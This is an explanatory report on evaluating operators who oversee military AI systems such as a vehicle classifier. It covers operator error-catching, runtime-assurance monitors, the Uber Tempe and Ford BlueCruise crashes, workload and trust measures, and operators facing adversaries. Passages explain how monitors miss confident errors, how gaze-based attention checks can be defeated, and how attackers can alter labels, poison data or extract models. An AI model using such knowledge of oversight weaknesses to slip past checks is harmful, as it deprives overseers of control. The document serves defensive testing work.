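Suppose the vehicle classifier gets 5 per cent of its labels wrong and the operator catches 80 per cent of the errors. Out of 10,000 vehicles, the classifier mislabels 500 and the operator catches 400 of these, so 100 wrong labels, or 1 per cent of all labels, get through.

Now suppose the classifier's errors fall on vehicles that people also find hard, because they are far away or half hidden by trees, and the operator catches only 40 per cent. The share that gets through is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 per cent, and 300 errors pass. The classifier is no less accurate than before. In general:

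P(error passes) = P(AI wrong) × P(operator misses the error, given that the AI is wrong)

The 80 per cent figure can be used in this formula only if it describes the operator's performance on the classifier's errors. An engineer who takes it from other cases assumes independence, meaning that the operator is no more likely to misjudge the vehicles that the classifier gets wrong than any others.

A careful test can still overestimate the share of classifier errors that the operator catches. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are hard to identify and the classifier makes all 500 of its errors on them. The operator catches 40 per cent of wrong labels on hard vehicles and about 84 per cent on easy ones. If testers plant wrong labels at random among all the vehicles, they will find that the operator catches 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 84, or about 80 per cent. In service the same operator catches only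 40 per cent, because all the classifier's errors are on hard vehicles.

Dependence can also make errors easier for the operator to catch. The classifier may misidentify a school bus that is obvious to a person, and if most of its errors are like that, fewer than 1 per cent will get past the operator. Testers can find out whether dependence helps or hurts only by collecting the classifier's real errors and showing them to operators.

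A second operator helps less than one might hope. If two operators each caught 80 per cent of errors independently, only 0.2 per cent of labels would be wrong and go undetected. If each caught 40 per cent, the figure would be 1.8 per cent, and it would be higher if both misread the same blurred picture.

Not every wrong label leads to a shot, so these figures are not themselves the probability of a mishap. But if nothing else in the chain changes, three times as many missed errors means three times the risk, which may move the hazard up a row in the matrix.

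### The operator as the fallback

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a component that they cannot fully verify in advance. A monitor checks the component while the system is running. If the component is about to exceed a safe limit, the monitor transfers control to something simpler that engineers trust more, such as a basic autopilot that levels an aircraft's wings. In some designs, the monitor transfers control to a person instead. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes runtime assurance among its recommended methods.

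The handover works only if several delays fit one after another into the time before harm occurs:

monitor detects + operator notices + operator understands and decides + operator acts + machine responds < time available

An average response time is not enough to check whether a design gives operators time to respond. If operators take two seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds and a roughly normal distribution, about one in ten will take longer than three seconds. A design that allows three seconds will not give those operators enough time. Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would respond contributed to the 737 MAX accidents.

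To measure realistic response times, testers need operators who don't know when the failure is coming. They should include failures after long uneventful stretches and at the end of a night shift, when operators will be least attentive and most tired. They also need cases in which the machine misidentifies the problem. The experiments on automation bias suggest that an operator may respond quickly to an alert and still accept the wrong label beside it.

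The monitor can also fail. One that looks for low scores will miss a school bus that the classifier labels a personnel carrier with a high score. If the monitor flags 90 per cent of the wrong labels, and the operator corrects 80 per cent of those but ignores everything without a flag, together they correct 72 per cent. With a 5 per cent error rate, 1.4 per cent of all labels then remain wrong, compared with 1 per cent if the monitor flagged every wrong label. Testers should therefore test the operator and the monitor together, including on cases where the monitor raises no flag.

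### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own driving system, which had been driving for about 19 minutes with one operator in the driver's seat. The sequence in the table comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

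| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent and that its permitted braking could not prevent it |
| About 1 | The operator looked back at the road |
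| 0.02 | The operator began to steer left |
| 0 | The vehicle hit the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The system tracked the woman until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. Investigators found that its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). Uber had also ruled out emergency braking when it could soften a crash but not prevent it. From 1.2 seconds before impact, the design relied on the operator.

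At about 40 mph, the Uber vehicle covered some 70 feet in the 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator took almost a second to start steering after she looked up, so a handover with 1.2 seconds left would have given even a quick person almost no time to brake. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. Uber's safeguard therefore depended on an operator who kept watching for the whole shift while the car drove itself.

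The investigators found that Uber's risk assessment procedures were inadequate and that it had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes with supervising a machine that usually works. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests without fully replacing their functions. It had also cut the crew from two operators to one. A new tablet display made monitoring simpler, but the remaining operator had more to do and nobody beside her to notice her using her phone. A camera inside the car gave Uber evidence of how attentive its operators were, but the company rarely looked at it.

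Uber's design treated the operator as the safeguard, but the NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's shortcomings as contributing factors. The investigators also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so the crash should not be put down to one careless employee. In *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, Appicharla (2024) treats the crash as a problem of human-system integration and argues that hazard analysis should cover people and organisations as well as technology. Appicharla also criticises PAS 1881, a British standard for trials of automated vehicles, for leaving cognitive and systemic bias out of its definitions.

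Uber later restored the second operator, began monitoring attentiveness in real time and let Volvo's braking system work during tests. Fortune reported that Uber told investigators its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Automatic braking ranks well above an instruction to pay attention in the military order of preference.

### Watching the driver's eyes

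Real-time monitoring by an operator can also fail. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at night, killing three people in total. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In San Antonio the car was travelling at about 75 mph and its driver was looking at the navigation system. In Philadelphia the car was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and its driver was impaired by alcohol. The investigators found no record of braking or steering by the driver or the car before either impact.

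Ford designed its cruise control not to slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving when the car was traveling above 65 mph. Ford feared the car would mistake signs and bridges for stopped traffic and brake unnecessarily in front of other drivers. Automatic emergency braking was a separate system, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of that system to react with enough confidence in such conditions. This left the driver as the main safeguard against hitting a stopped car at highway speed. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road but did not specifically mention the 65 mph limit.

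Ford's system used a camera on the steering column to alert drivers who looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, in which a car at 75 mph travels about 550 feet. A brief glance at the road reset the timer. If a half-second glance was enough, a driver could repeatedly look away for four and a half seconds and spend 90 per cent of the journey looking elsewhere without an alert. The system also could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB recommended that Ford detect short distractions that add up over a longer period.

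In a statement carried by KVIA, Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" in BlueCruise. That is compatible with the criticism, because the camera recorded where drivers were looking, as Ford intended, but the design's safety depended on whether they understood what was ahead. A programme that offers gaze data as evidence of attention has to show that gaze is a good indicator of attention.

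### How much to rely on the operator

The main reason to keep an operator is that people can deal with situations no engineer has described to them. The order of preference helps only with hazards that somebody has identified. Uber's engineers had made no provision for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but almost any driver would know how to respond to one. In both Ford crashes, another driver had just avoided the same stopped vehicles. The driver of a Chevrolet in San Antonio changed lanes quickly, and the driver of a Hyundai in Philadelphia swerved but then lost control and hit the barriers.

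Accident statistics also understate what people contribute to safety, because investigators study the crashes that drivers failed to prevent and have no comparable record of the ones that drivers did prevent. As the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems points out, removing the operator moves the responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester, who must then foresee what an operator might have handled on the spot.

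One argument against relying on the operator as a safeguard is that supervising a reliable machine demands less constant attention than driving. A driver has to look at the road, but a supervisor can stop looking for minutes at a time, usually without consequence. Better automation may make this worse. Suppose a classifier's error rate falls from 5 to 1 per cent. If the operator still catches 80 per cent of the errors, uncaught errors fall from 1 to 0.2 per cent of labels. If errors become so rare that the operator stops expecting them and catches only 40 per cent, uncaught errors fall only to 0.6 per cent, and the system loses half the benefit of the better classifier.

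The time available and the operator's own information probably matter more than any general view of human reliability. An operator with ten minutes and a clear view of the video has a good chance of recognising a school bus, but one with two seconds and a text label has almost none. Where nobody has tested the operator under realistic conditions, the cautious course is to keep the operator to handle surprises but assume no intervention when estimating the risk. The programme would then have to make the system acceptable even if every wrong label, 5 per cent of the total, got through. It could do this with a better classifier or tighter limits on what a unit may do with a label.

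## Usability, workload, training and trust in suitability evaluation

A safety engineer who wants to rely on operators to check the system needs evidence that ordinary operators can do so in service. Defence testers would normally collect that evidence in the suitability evaluation by watching representative users at work, questioning them and recording what they do when the system is wrong. A binding manual lists eight items for testers to evaluate, and a 2024 framework offers thirteen concepts as guidance.

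### The manual's eight items

Paragraph 3.3 of Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 lists the eight items under the heading of human-machine integration. The classifier questions in the table are invented.

| Item | What testers evaluate | A question about the vehicle classifier |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Tasks | What the system, including the human, should do, how, and what might prevent it | Who does what between a label and a decision to fire? |
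| (b) Usability | The user's experience, the interfaces and ease of use | Can the operator quickly enlarge the picture behind a label? |
| (c) Task performance | How often the system does its tasks correctly, how often it does unintended ones, how fast it responds and how much work it can handle | How many feeds can it process before the labels lag? |
| (d) Prediction | How well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected performance envelope | What does the operator expect to see when a school bus appears? |
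| (e) Confidence | Whether confidence exists between user and system, including the user's ability to interpret its decisions | Does the operator believe the labels? |
| (f) Unexpected behaviour | Whether the user can recognise it and react to it | Does the operator notice that the labels are getting worse as the lens fogs up? |
| (g) Instructions and resources | Whether users have what they need to operate, maintain and support the system | Does the handbook mention that there is no "unknown" label? |
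| (h) Teaming | Whether the human-machine team is effective and suitable | Do crews find more of the right vehicles with the classifier than without it? |

Items (c) and (e) cover less than they appear to. In item (c), "workload" means the amount of work the system can handle, so the list never explicitly mentions strain on the operator. Item (e) covers whether operators have confidence in the system, but not whether the system deserves it. An operator who believed every label would satisfy item (e), even if a third of the labels were wrong.

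Testers may go beyond the list, because it is open-ended. The manual elsewhere calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators", which gives them grounds to measure strain. But a programme short of money could cover all eight items without measuring operator workload or trust calibration.

### Thirteen concepts for understanding, deciding and acting

The Pentagon's 2024 framework, which contains the school bus example, is more detailed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises it. The framework follows the observe-orient-decide-act loop, US Air Force officer John Boyd's model of decision-making in combat. Its concepts fall into three groups, depending on whether the operator has to understand the situation, decide whether to use the AI, or act through it.

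| The operator must | Concept | What testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Mental models | Find out how operators think the system works and how well they can predict its behaviour |
| Understand | Boundary awareness | Check what operators know about the system's limits |
| Understand | Situational awareness | Measure what operators know about their surroundings by more than self-report |
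| Understand | Information quality: objectivity | Compare the information's accuracy and uncertainty with what operators need |
| Understand | Information quality: utility | Test whether the information helps operators complete their tasks |
| Understand | Information quality: interpretability | Measure whether operators understand the information during realistic spikes in workload |
| Understand | Explainable AI | State which definition the test uses, and measure how explanations affect decisions and missions |
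| Decide | Trust and reliance | Measure trust across operating conditions and compare it with the system's performance |
| Decide | Emergence | Pay for free-play trials and follow up any behaviour that nobody planned |
| Decide | Workload | Measure workload in normal and abnormal conditions, within safety limits |
| Act | Function allocation | Require the programme to submit it as part of the assurance case |
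| Act | Usability | Examine each subsystem in developmental testing and the whole in operational testing |
| Act | Training quality | Test representative operators, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews |

Function allocation means assigning each task, with its authority and responsibility, to the human or the machine. Emergence is behaviour that nobody designed but that arises when people and machines interact.

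The classifier's screen illustrates the three kinds of information quality. If the top score for a vehicle is 0.26, a display that shows only the label lacks objectivity because it leaves out the uncertainty. Adding the score makes the display more objective, but the score has little utility if operators do the same thing whatever its value. It is also not interpretable if a tired operator with six feeds doesn't realise that 0.26 is low.

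The framework suggests ways to measure each concept, but no off-the-shelf measures were found for explainable AI or emergence, and several other concepts still need new survey scales. The framework covers operator workload and situational awareness, which are not on the manual's list. The manual covers maintenance and support, which are not separate entries among the framework's thirteen concepts.

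### Terms that are easy to confuse

A mental model is the operator's idea of how the system works, while boundary awareness is knowledge of the conditions in which it stops working well. The school bus operator has a wrong mental model because he or she believes that the classifier can decline to answer. A colleague might know that it always guesses but not that its guesses get much worse at dusk. Someone who has learned only the rule "don't use it at dusk" may not expect errors when fog makes the picture just as dim at noon. Testers can check mental models by describing a new scene and asking the operator what the screen will show. They can check boundary awareness by asking the operator which conditions will lead to more errors and comparing the answers with measured error rates.

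Actual situational awareness is what operators know about their surroundings and what is about to happen there, while perceived situational awareness is how much they think they know. An operator who has missed a vehicle can't account for it in a self-rating. Low actual awareness is most dangerous when perceived awareness is high, because the operator has no reason to look again. The framework therefore recommends measures beyond self-report, but advises programmes to commit to these only if they will fund them.

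Trust is a belief about the system, while reliance means using it, especially when the outcome is uncertain. An operator who receives forty labels a minute from a classifier may accept them all without trusting any. Another operator may trust the classifier but still identify vehicles by eye out of habit.

Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which the Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems treats as a system feature that testers can measure more objectively. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as the user's belief that the system will be helpful and safe in a given scenario. The scenario matters because an operator's trust in a classifier can be justified at noon but not at dusk.

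An explanation gives the operator the reasons for a particular output, for instance that a label rested mainly on a vehicle's high sides. Transparency usually means that the operator can see what the system is doing, such as which camera it is using and how low its top score is. Traceability lets an engineer or investigator work out afterwards how the system came to behave as it did, using records such as the training data and the log of a particular night. A fully traceable classifier may offer its operator no explanation. An explanation can also persuade people of a wrong answer, and the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant average benefit from showing one. Testers therefore need to measure how explanations affect decisions, since operators may like an explanation that makes their decisions worse.

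### What the common scales measure

The usual questionnaire for workload is NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, operators rate six factors from 0 to 100, with higher ratings meaning a heavier load. In the original version they also compare the factors in 15 pairs, choosing the one that contributed more to their workload, and the number of times they choose a factor becomes its weight. Many testers skip the pairs and take a plain average. Suppose an operator gives these answers after an hour with six video feeds:

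| Factor | Rating | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 75 | 4 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 |
| Poor performance | 40 | 2 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The plain average is 55, and the weighted score is 1,045 divided by 15, or about 70. A reported score is therefore hard to compare with others unless it is labelled as weighted or unweighted.

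No generally accepted score marks the point at which people start to fail, so the index works best for comparing two displays or two crew sizes on the same task. It can miss a short overload, such as two very busy minutes in an hour, because the operator gives one set of ratings for the whole period. A low score can also be a problem, since people with almost nothing to do may stop paying attention. Testers can add a simple second task and time the responses to it, or record heart rate and eye movements.

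The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures situational awareness by comparing what operators know with the facts. Testers stop a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blank the screens and ask questions at three levels. They might ask how many vehicles are on feed three, which of them threatens the convoy and which will reach the bridge first. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Testers should report it separately for each level, because an operator who scores 90 per cent on the first and 40 per cent on the last sees the vehicles but often fails to predict their movements, and a combined score would hide this.

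SAGAT requires testers to freeze the task, which they can do in a simulation but not in a live exercise. It also depends on memory, because the screen is blank during the questions. An operator who could have found a number on the screen in one second gets no credit for that. The Situation Present Assessment Method leaves the displays on and times the answers while the work continues, but the questions add to the workload. Under both methods a high score can hide an important omission, since an operator who answers nine out of ten questions correctly may still have missed a school bus.

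The System Usability Scale (SUS) consists of ten statements, alternately favourable and unfavourable, that users rate from 1 to 5. Testers score each favourable statement as the rating minus 1 and each unfavourable one as 5 minus the rating, then multiply the total by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. A user who gives 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one earns 3 points on each, for a SUS score of 75. This score is not the percentage of the interface that works or of users who like it. The average SUS score is about 68 by a common benchmark, which is based mostly on civilian products.

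The scale doesn't identify which part of the interface is causing trouble. A misleading design can also score well. A screen that shows only one clear label may score higher than one that also shows the classifier's uncertainty, because it is simpler to use. Small samples also make the average score imprecise. If eight operators average 75 with a standard deviation of 15, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 88, a range that includes both mediocre and excellent interfaces.

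The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine statements, each rated from 1 to 7. Four are about how well the operator understands the system and five are about how well it performs, and testers average the two groups separately. The school bus operator would probably give high ratings for understanding and believe them. The performance average has no ideal value, because a 6 is welcome if the classifier is right 98 per cent of the time but alarming if it is right only 68 per cent. Testers can interpret it only alongside the classifier's measured accuracy in the same conditions.

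### Why testers need behaviour, surveys and interviews

The framework's suggested measures include behavioural tests, surveys and interviews. A log might show that an operator accepted a wrong label at dusk after two seconds, but not why. If an interview reveals that the operator wrongly believed the camera switches to infrared at dusk, the handbook needs correcting. If workload ratings are high and the operator says there was no time to look, the crew may need another person. If the commander had been praising speed all week, the unit needs different orders.

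Surveys produce comparable figures from many people, which interviews can't easily do, and they may reveal a problem that the log doesn't show. If operators report low trust but accept 99 per cent of the labels, they may lack the time or authority to reject them. Survey answers can also conflict with the log, for example when operators report that they check every label but have opened the picture for only one in five. In interviews, people reconstruct their reasons afterwards and may not criticise equipment in front of their commander, so it helps to interview operators alone and before any group debriefing.

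Researchers at the US Army's Armaments Center have combined these methods. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues describe collecting trust measures from more than 80 soldiers in tabletop exercises, mock battles, simulations and engineering events. They developed a questionnaire for AI-enabled weapons. They also accompanied soldiers on a live exercise, filmed possible HSI problems, and set up a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems. The live exercise can reveal problems that questionnaires don't cover, and the virtual version lets researchers repeat a situation while changing one thing at a time.

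### A worked example of calibration

Suppose testers record 1,000 of the classifier's labels, 900 in daylight and 100 at dusk, and note whether the operators accepted each one.

| Condition | Label | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | Correct | 849 | 33 | 882 |
| Daylight | Wrong | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Dusk | Correct | 67 | 1 | 68 |
| Dusk | Wrong | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| Both | Correct | 916 | 34 | 950 |
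| Both | Wrong | 34 | 16 | 50 |

Overall, the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, and the operators accept 95 per cent of its labels. Their decision to accept or reject a label is correct 93 per cent of the time. Anyone who saw only these totals might conclude that trust was well calibrated.

In fact the operators accept 95 per cent of the labels in both conditions, while the classifier's accuracy falls from 98 per cent in daylight to 68 per cent at dusk. They rely on it slightly too little in daylight, by 3 percentage points, and far too much at dusk, by 27 points. The average hides this because nine-tenths of the labels come from daylight:

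0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 27 = 0

Operators catch two-thirds of the errors in daylight but only one in eight at dusk. With 32 wrong labels at dusk, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that catch rate runs from about 4 to 29 per cent, so the problem is unlikely to be chance. (This treats each decision as independent. If all the dusk decisions came from two or three operators, the result would be less certain.)

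The overall figure also depends on how much of the test took place at dusk. Accepted errors make up 3.4 per cent of all labels in the test, but with the same operators and classifier they would make up about 14 per cent for a unit that sees half its vehicles at dusk.

Even within one condition, the acceptance rate can equal the accuracy when operators can't tell correct labels from wrong ones. If operators at dusk accepted 68 of the 100 labels at random, the two rates would match, but they would still accept about 22 of the 32 wrong labels. It is better to report the acceptance rates for correct and wrong labels separately. In daylight, operators accept 96 per cent of correct labels and 33 per cent of wrong ones, so they can usually tell them apart, but they mostly can't at dusk, when the rates are 99 and 88 per cent.

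Telling operators to be more sceptical at dusk may achieve little, because if they can't see the vehicles clearly, they will reject good labels along with bad ones. They may need a better camera, or the unit may need a rule against acting on labels at dusk.

### Crews who have no choice

All the operators in this example had the classifier switched on, so the table shows whether they accepted its labels but not whether they would have chosen to use it. If the test plan requires every crew to use the system on every run, usage will be 100 per cent even among crews that plan to switch it off after the test. Operators may also accept more labels than usual because they think the evaluators want them to.

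Testers often have good reasons to require crews to use the system during a test. Range time is expensive, and testers need enough runs with the system to measure its performance. Compulsory use is also realistic if crews will have no choice once the system is in service. In that case, the programme should state that use is compulsory in the concept of employment, which describes who will use the system, how and for what task.

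If crews will be free to choose whether to use the classifier, some of the test runs should let them choose. They need a workable alternative, such as identifying vehicles by eye, and should be told clearly that both methods are acceptable. Testers can then record when crews turn the classifier on and off, and whether they return to it after an error.

Letting crews choose when to use the classifier introduces a different bias. They will tend to use it where they expect it to do well, so its results in those runs may overstate its benefit. Testers can address this by randomly assigning runs to compulsory or free use. Suppose crews succeed in 60 per cent of runs without the classifier and 80 per cent with it, but turn it on in only 30 per cent of the free-use runs. If their choices are unrelated to how much it helps, the benefit is 20 percentage points when they use it and about 6 points across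 all free-use runs.

### Judging the training

A "golden" crew has more skill or experience with the system than the units that will receive it. After months with the developers, its members may know things that no course teaches, such as which roads cause the classifier to make errors. Results from such a crew show what is possible with the system but provide little evidence about the training.

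Comparing ordinary crews with an experienced "golden" crew can still be useful when the ordinary crews do badly. If only the ordinary crews fail, a better course might help, as long as it can teach in days what the golden crew learned in months. If the golden crew fails too, more training is unlikely to make up for the design's flaws.

A record of who completed training doesn't show whether operators will catch the AI's mistakes. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training in AI, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Testers should give newly trained operators wrong labels, see what they do, and repeat the test some months later. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that people often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over tasks, and it recommends also considering evaluations of operators after fielding.

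### What is still missing for human-machine teams

Testers have established ways to measure a person's workload and a classifier's accuracy, but fewer ways to measure how well the person and the classifier work together. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems described the metrics for human-machine teams as "still evolving" in February 2025, and the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems called them "not yet comprehensive or mature" that September.

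The February guidebook gives the example of a person and an AI-managed sensor that watch a large area together. They may split the area or share it, and the division may change during the mission. Suppose the operator watches the north and the AI watches the south, until the AI turns its sensor to follow a convoy. If the operator takes 40 seconds to notice, nobody watches the south during that time. Their individual scores could still both be excellent, because the operator may have missed nothing in the north and the AI may have tracked the convoy perfectly. To find the gap, testers have to record who was responsible for each part of the area at each moment.

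The guidebook proposes measures in three areas. Team perspective covers what each member knows and whether information reaches the member who needs it. Cooperative behaviour covers how members hand tasks to each other and whether they keep to the same objective. Resourcing covers what members need to keep working under stress, including the operator's attention and the machine's power and processing capacity. Researchers have extensively studied how to measure perspective and cooperation, but have done relatively little work on the link between resources and team effectiveness. This makes it hard to use a test with a rested crew to predict how the same team will perform when the crew is exhausted.

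Good results alone aren't sufficient evidence either, because a test can cover only a small part of the conditions a team will meet. The guidebook therefore calls for testers to establish whether the team made its decisions for valid reasons. A crew that identified the school bus only because it had seen the same bus in rehearsal might fail to identify a different one.

The September guidebook recommends measuring role clarity, situational awareness and communication, with tests that depend on the operator's role. If a person must approve each recommendation, testers should focus on whether the interface supports an informed decision. If the person intervenes only in exceptional cases, testers should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively. A system may move between these arrangements during a mission, so testers also have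 to examine the transitions and what happens when nobody responds. The guidebook acknowledges that the methods assume predictable human responses and stable machine behaviour, and that these assumptions may not hold under stress.

### Work on calibrated trust

In 2023 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and a Pentagon research office set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). According to the university's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, no established standards existed at the time for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI. The Armaments Center's work with soldiers, which was part of CaTE, addresses this gap by measuring the trust of people who use the weapons.

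Other work linked to the centre is more about building a trustworthy system. *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025) offers development teams practical guidance on promoting trustworthiness while they prepare their data. Better data might make the classifier more accurate at dusk, but testers would still have to find out whether operators knew how accurate it was.

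The same limit applies to a metric that *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes for the Pentagon's developmental testers. The test lead goes through checklists with the programme manager and other experts. One checklist covers whether end users helped to develop the requirements and will have a way to report problems. The answers generate recommendations for the test plan. For example, if a programme has no procedure for replacing the AI model, the recommendation is to ask the developers to demonstrate how they would retrain and redeploy it.

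Pomales and Charnetzki adopt a definition of trustworthiness that concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A classifier could meet it and still misclassify a school bus as a personnel carrier. The metric may help inexperienced testers plan their work, and its developers are looking for partners to validate it in pilots. But it scores the development process, so even a perfect score would not show which labels operators accept. To find that out, a programme has to log operators' decisions in each operating condition and compare them with the correct answers.

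## The operator in cybersecurity evaluation

The classifier's extra errors at dusk came from poor light. An adversary can cause errors deliberately, choosing the vehicle and the moment. Security testers therefore need to know how operators behave when someone is trying to mislead them, reach the system through them or take it away from them.

### The operator's four security roles

An operator is a target of deception when an adversary tampers with a system to change what the operator believes or does. Someone might disguise a missile truck so that the classifier labels it a bus, but the attack succeeds only if the operator lets the truck pass. A threat model of human oversight published in 2025 treats overseers as possible targets. Testing the model alone would show only how often the label changed. To measure how vulnerable operators are, testers need matched cases with and without altered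 outputs, and operators who don't know which they are seeing. If the operators decide correctly on 90 per cent of the unaltered cases and 60 per cent of the altered ones, the manipulation has reduced their accuracy by 30 percentage points.

Operators can also expose a system by accident. One might paste a video frame into an outside chatbot for a second opinion, or leave a console unlocked during a break. If the developer retrains the classifier on operators' corrections, careless corrections become bad training data. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 lists "inadvertent" as well as malicious data poisoning among its examples of what test plans must account for. A quiz on the security rules is weak evidence of how operators behave, since people may know a rule and still break it when the approved method is slow. Testers need records of the files operators moved, the sessions they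 left open and the corrections they entered during ordinary busy shifts.

Operators may notice tampering that automatic monitoring misses, because they can compare the label with the picture. Testers have to count false alarms as well as correct detections. Suppose they alter 20 of 1,000 labels, and operators report 12 of those and 49 of the other 980. The operators have caught 60 per cent of the tampering with a false alarm rate of only 5 per cent, but only 12 of their 61 reports are correct. If an adversary altered one label in 10,000, the same rates would produce more than 800 false reports for each correct one, and whoever received them might stop reading them. Testers should therefore also record who received each report, how quickly, and what they did about it.

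The operator's last role is to help restore the system or to work without it. Testers need to know how long the unit takes to resume its mission and how well it performs in the meantime. For the classifier, this means measuring how well operators identify vehicles by eye after months of relying on the labels. Tampering also leaves false records. If it began on Monday and somebody discovers it on Thursday, the crew has to work out which of three days' labels to discard and which decisions to reconsider.

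A crew that switches smoothly to identifying vehicles by eye when the screens fail may still miss a false label, so success in an outage drill is not evidence that operators can detect deception.

### Why a false output is harder to notice than an outage

*Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) uses an invented emergency dispatch system to illustrate cyber testing. In one sample finding, an attacker cuts off navigation data so that a terminal can't display vehicle locations. The same route into the system could let an attacker change the data. A dispatcher would notice missing locations and could radio the crews, but would have no obvious reason to call if the display showed an ambulance on the wrong street.

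Missing displays are unusual and therefore stand out, but operators routinely encounter wrong labels from a classifier. Suppose an operator sees 200 labels in a shift and the classifier gets 5 per cent of them wrong, an average of ten errors per shift. An adversary who adds six more brings the total to 16. Even an operator who knew about every error could conclude little from that total, because 16 or more errors would occur by chance in about one shift in 23. The classifier's accuracy would have fallen only from 95 to 92 per cent, but the six extra errors could all be on the vehicles that mattered most.

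The operator's own view helps only if the adversary hasn't affected it too. An adversary who alters the video before it reaches the classifier can make the picture and the label agree. The operator then needs a source independent of that feed, such as a second sensor with its own link or a soldier who can see the road.

Operators may also correct a false label without realising that an attacker caused it. In a suitability test this counts as a success, since the operator made the right decision. In a security evaluation it is only a partial success, because nobody has told the defenders and the attack can continue against other crews.

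### Evidence from planted errors

Two of the medical experiments described earlier resemble an attack, because the researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong advice and attributed it to an AI. The wrong advice lowered the doctors' scores, even those of very experienced radiologists. In the mammogram study, the suggestions were all correct at first. An attacker who waits until a system has a good record would have the same advantage.

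These scores count correct diagnoses, so they are better evidence of whether deception misleads people than of whether people detect it. A doctor who rejected a bad recommendation might have thought the AI was mistaken, without suspecting that a person had altered it. The results could also understate the danger from a real adversary, who can pick the cases in which a false answer is most believable. However, operators with military security training may be more suspicious than doctors in a study.

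Testers who want to measure detection directly can surprise each operator only once, because an operator who has discovered one altered label will expect more tampering and look harder for it. The sample size for an unwarned test is therefore the number of operators, however many labels each one sees. If 12 of 20 operators report their first altered label, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. Testers can then warn the same operators and continue the test to measure how much a warning helps. They should keep counting false alarms in this second phase, because operators who expect tampering may start to reject good labels.

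### What the test manuals require

US cyber test policy distinguishes ordinary operators from cyber defenders, who monitor networks, investigate alerts and remove intruders. A defender might notice an unusual login but never see the operator's video, while the operator might see a bus in that video but not see the login.

Paragraph 3.4 of Manual 5000.101, on survivability, is about attacks on the AI and does not mention people. It requires tests to cover poisoning, evasion, interrogation (querying a system to get information from it) and extraction. The manual's glossary defines extraction as retrieving information from data "using AI techniques", which describes an ordinary use of AI. In a list of attacks, the term would normally mean copying a model or recovering its training data. The Department of War's Manual 5000.103, on cyber developmental testing, is clearer and refers to "model extraction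 attacks".

The user's ability to recognise unexpected behaviour appears in a different paragraph of Manual 5000.101, as item (f) of the human-machine integration list. But a plausible false label may not look unexpected, so testers could examine item (f) thoroughly without trying to deceive an operator.

Paragraph 3.4 does require testers to follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024). This manual covers survivability testing for defence systems in general and has much more about people. Operational testers must use trained operators, "including cyber defenders", and try to disrupt critical functions "while the users are conducting missions". They then observe how users, maintainers and defenders respond until the system is fully working again. The manual does not exclude generative AI, so its requirements also apply to the language model that summarises video.

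| Stage | Cyber defenders | Ordinary operators |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames to plan developmental tests (Manual 5000.103) | Join if available | Must join |
| Developmental tests (Manual 5000.103) | Join where practicable, and testers evaluate their procedures and planned tools | Join where practicable |
| Before an operational attack (Manual 5000.99) | Testers assess what they know in advance | No matching requirement |
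| During or after the attack (Manual 5000.99) | Testers record what they observe and do | Testers record what they observe and do |
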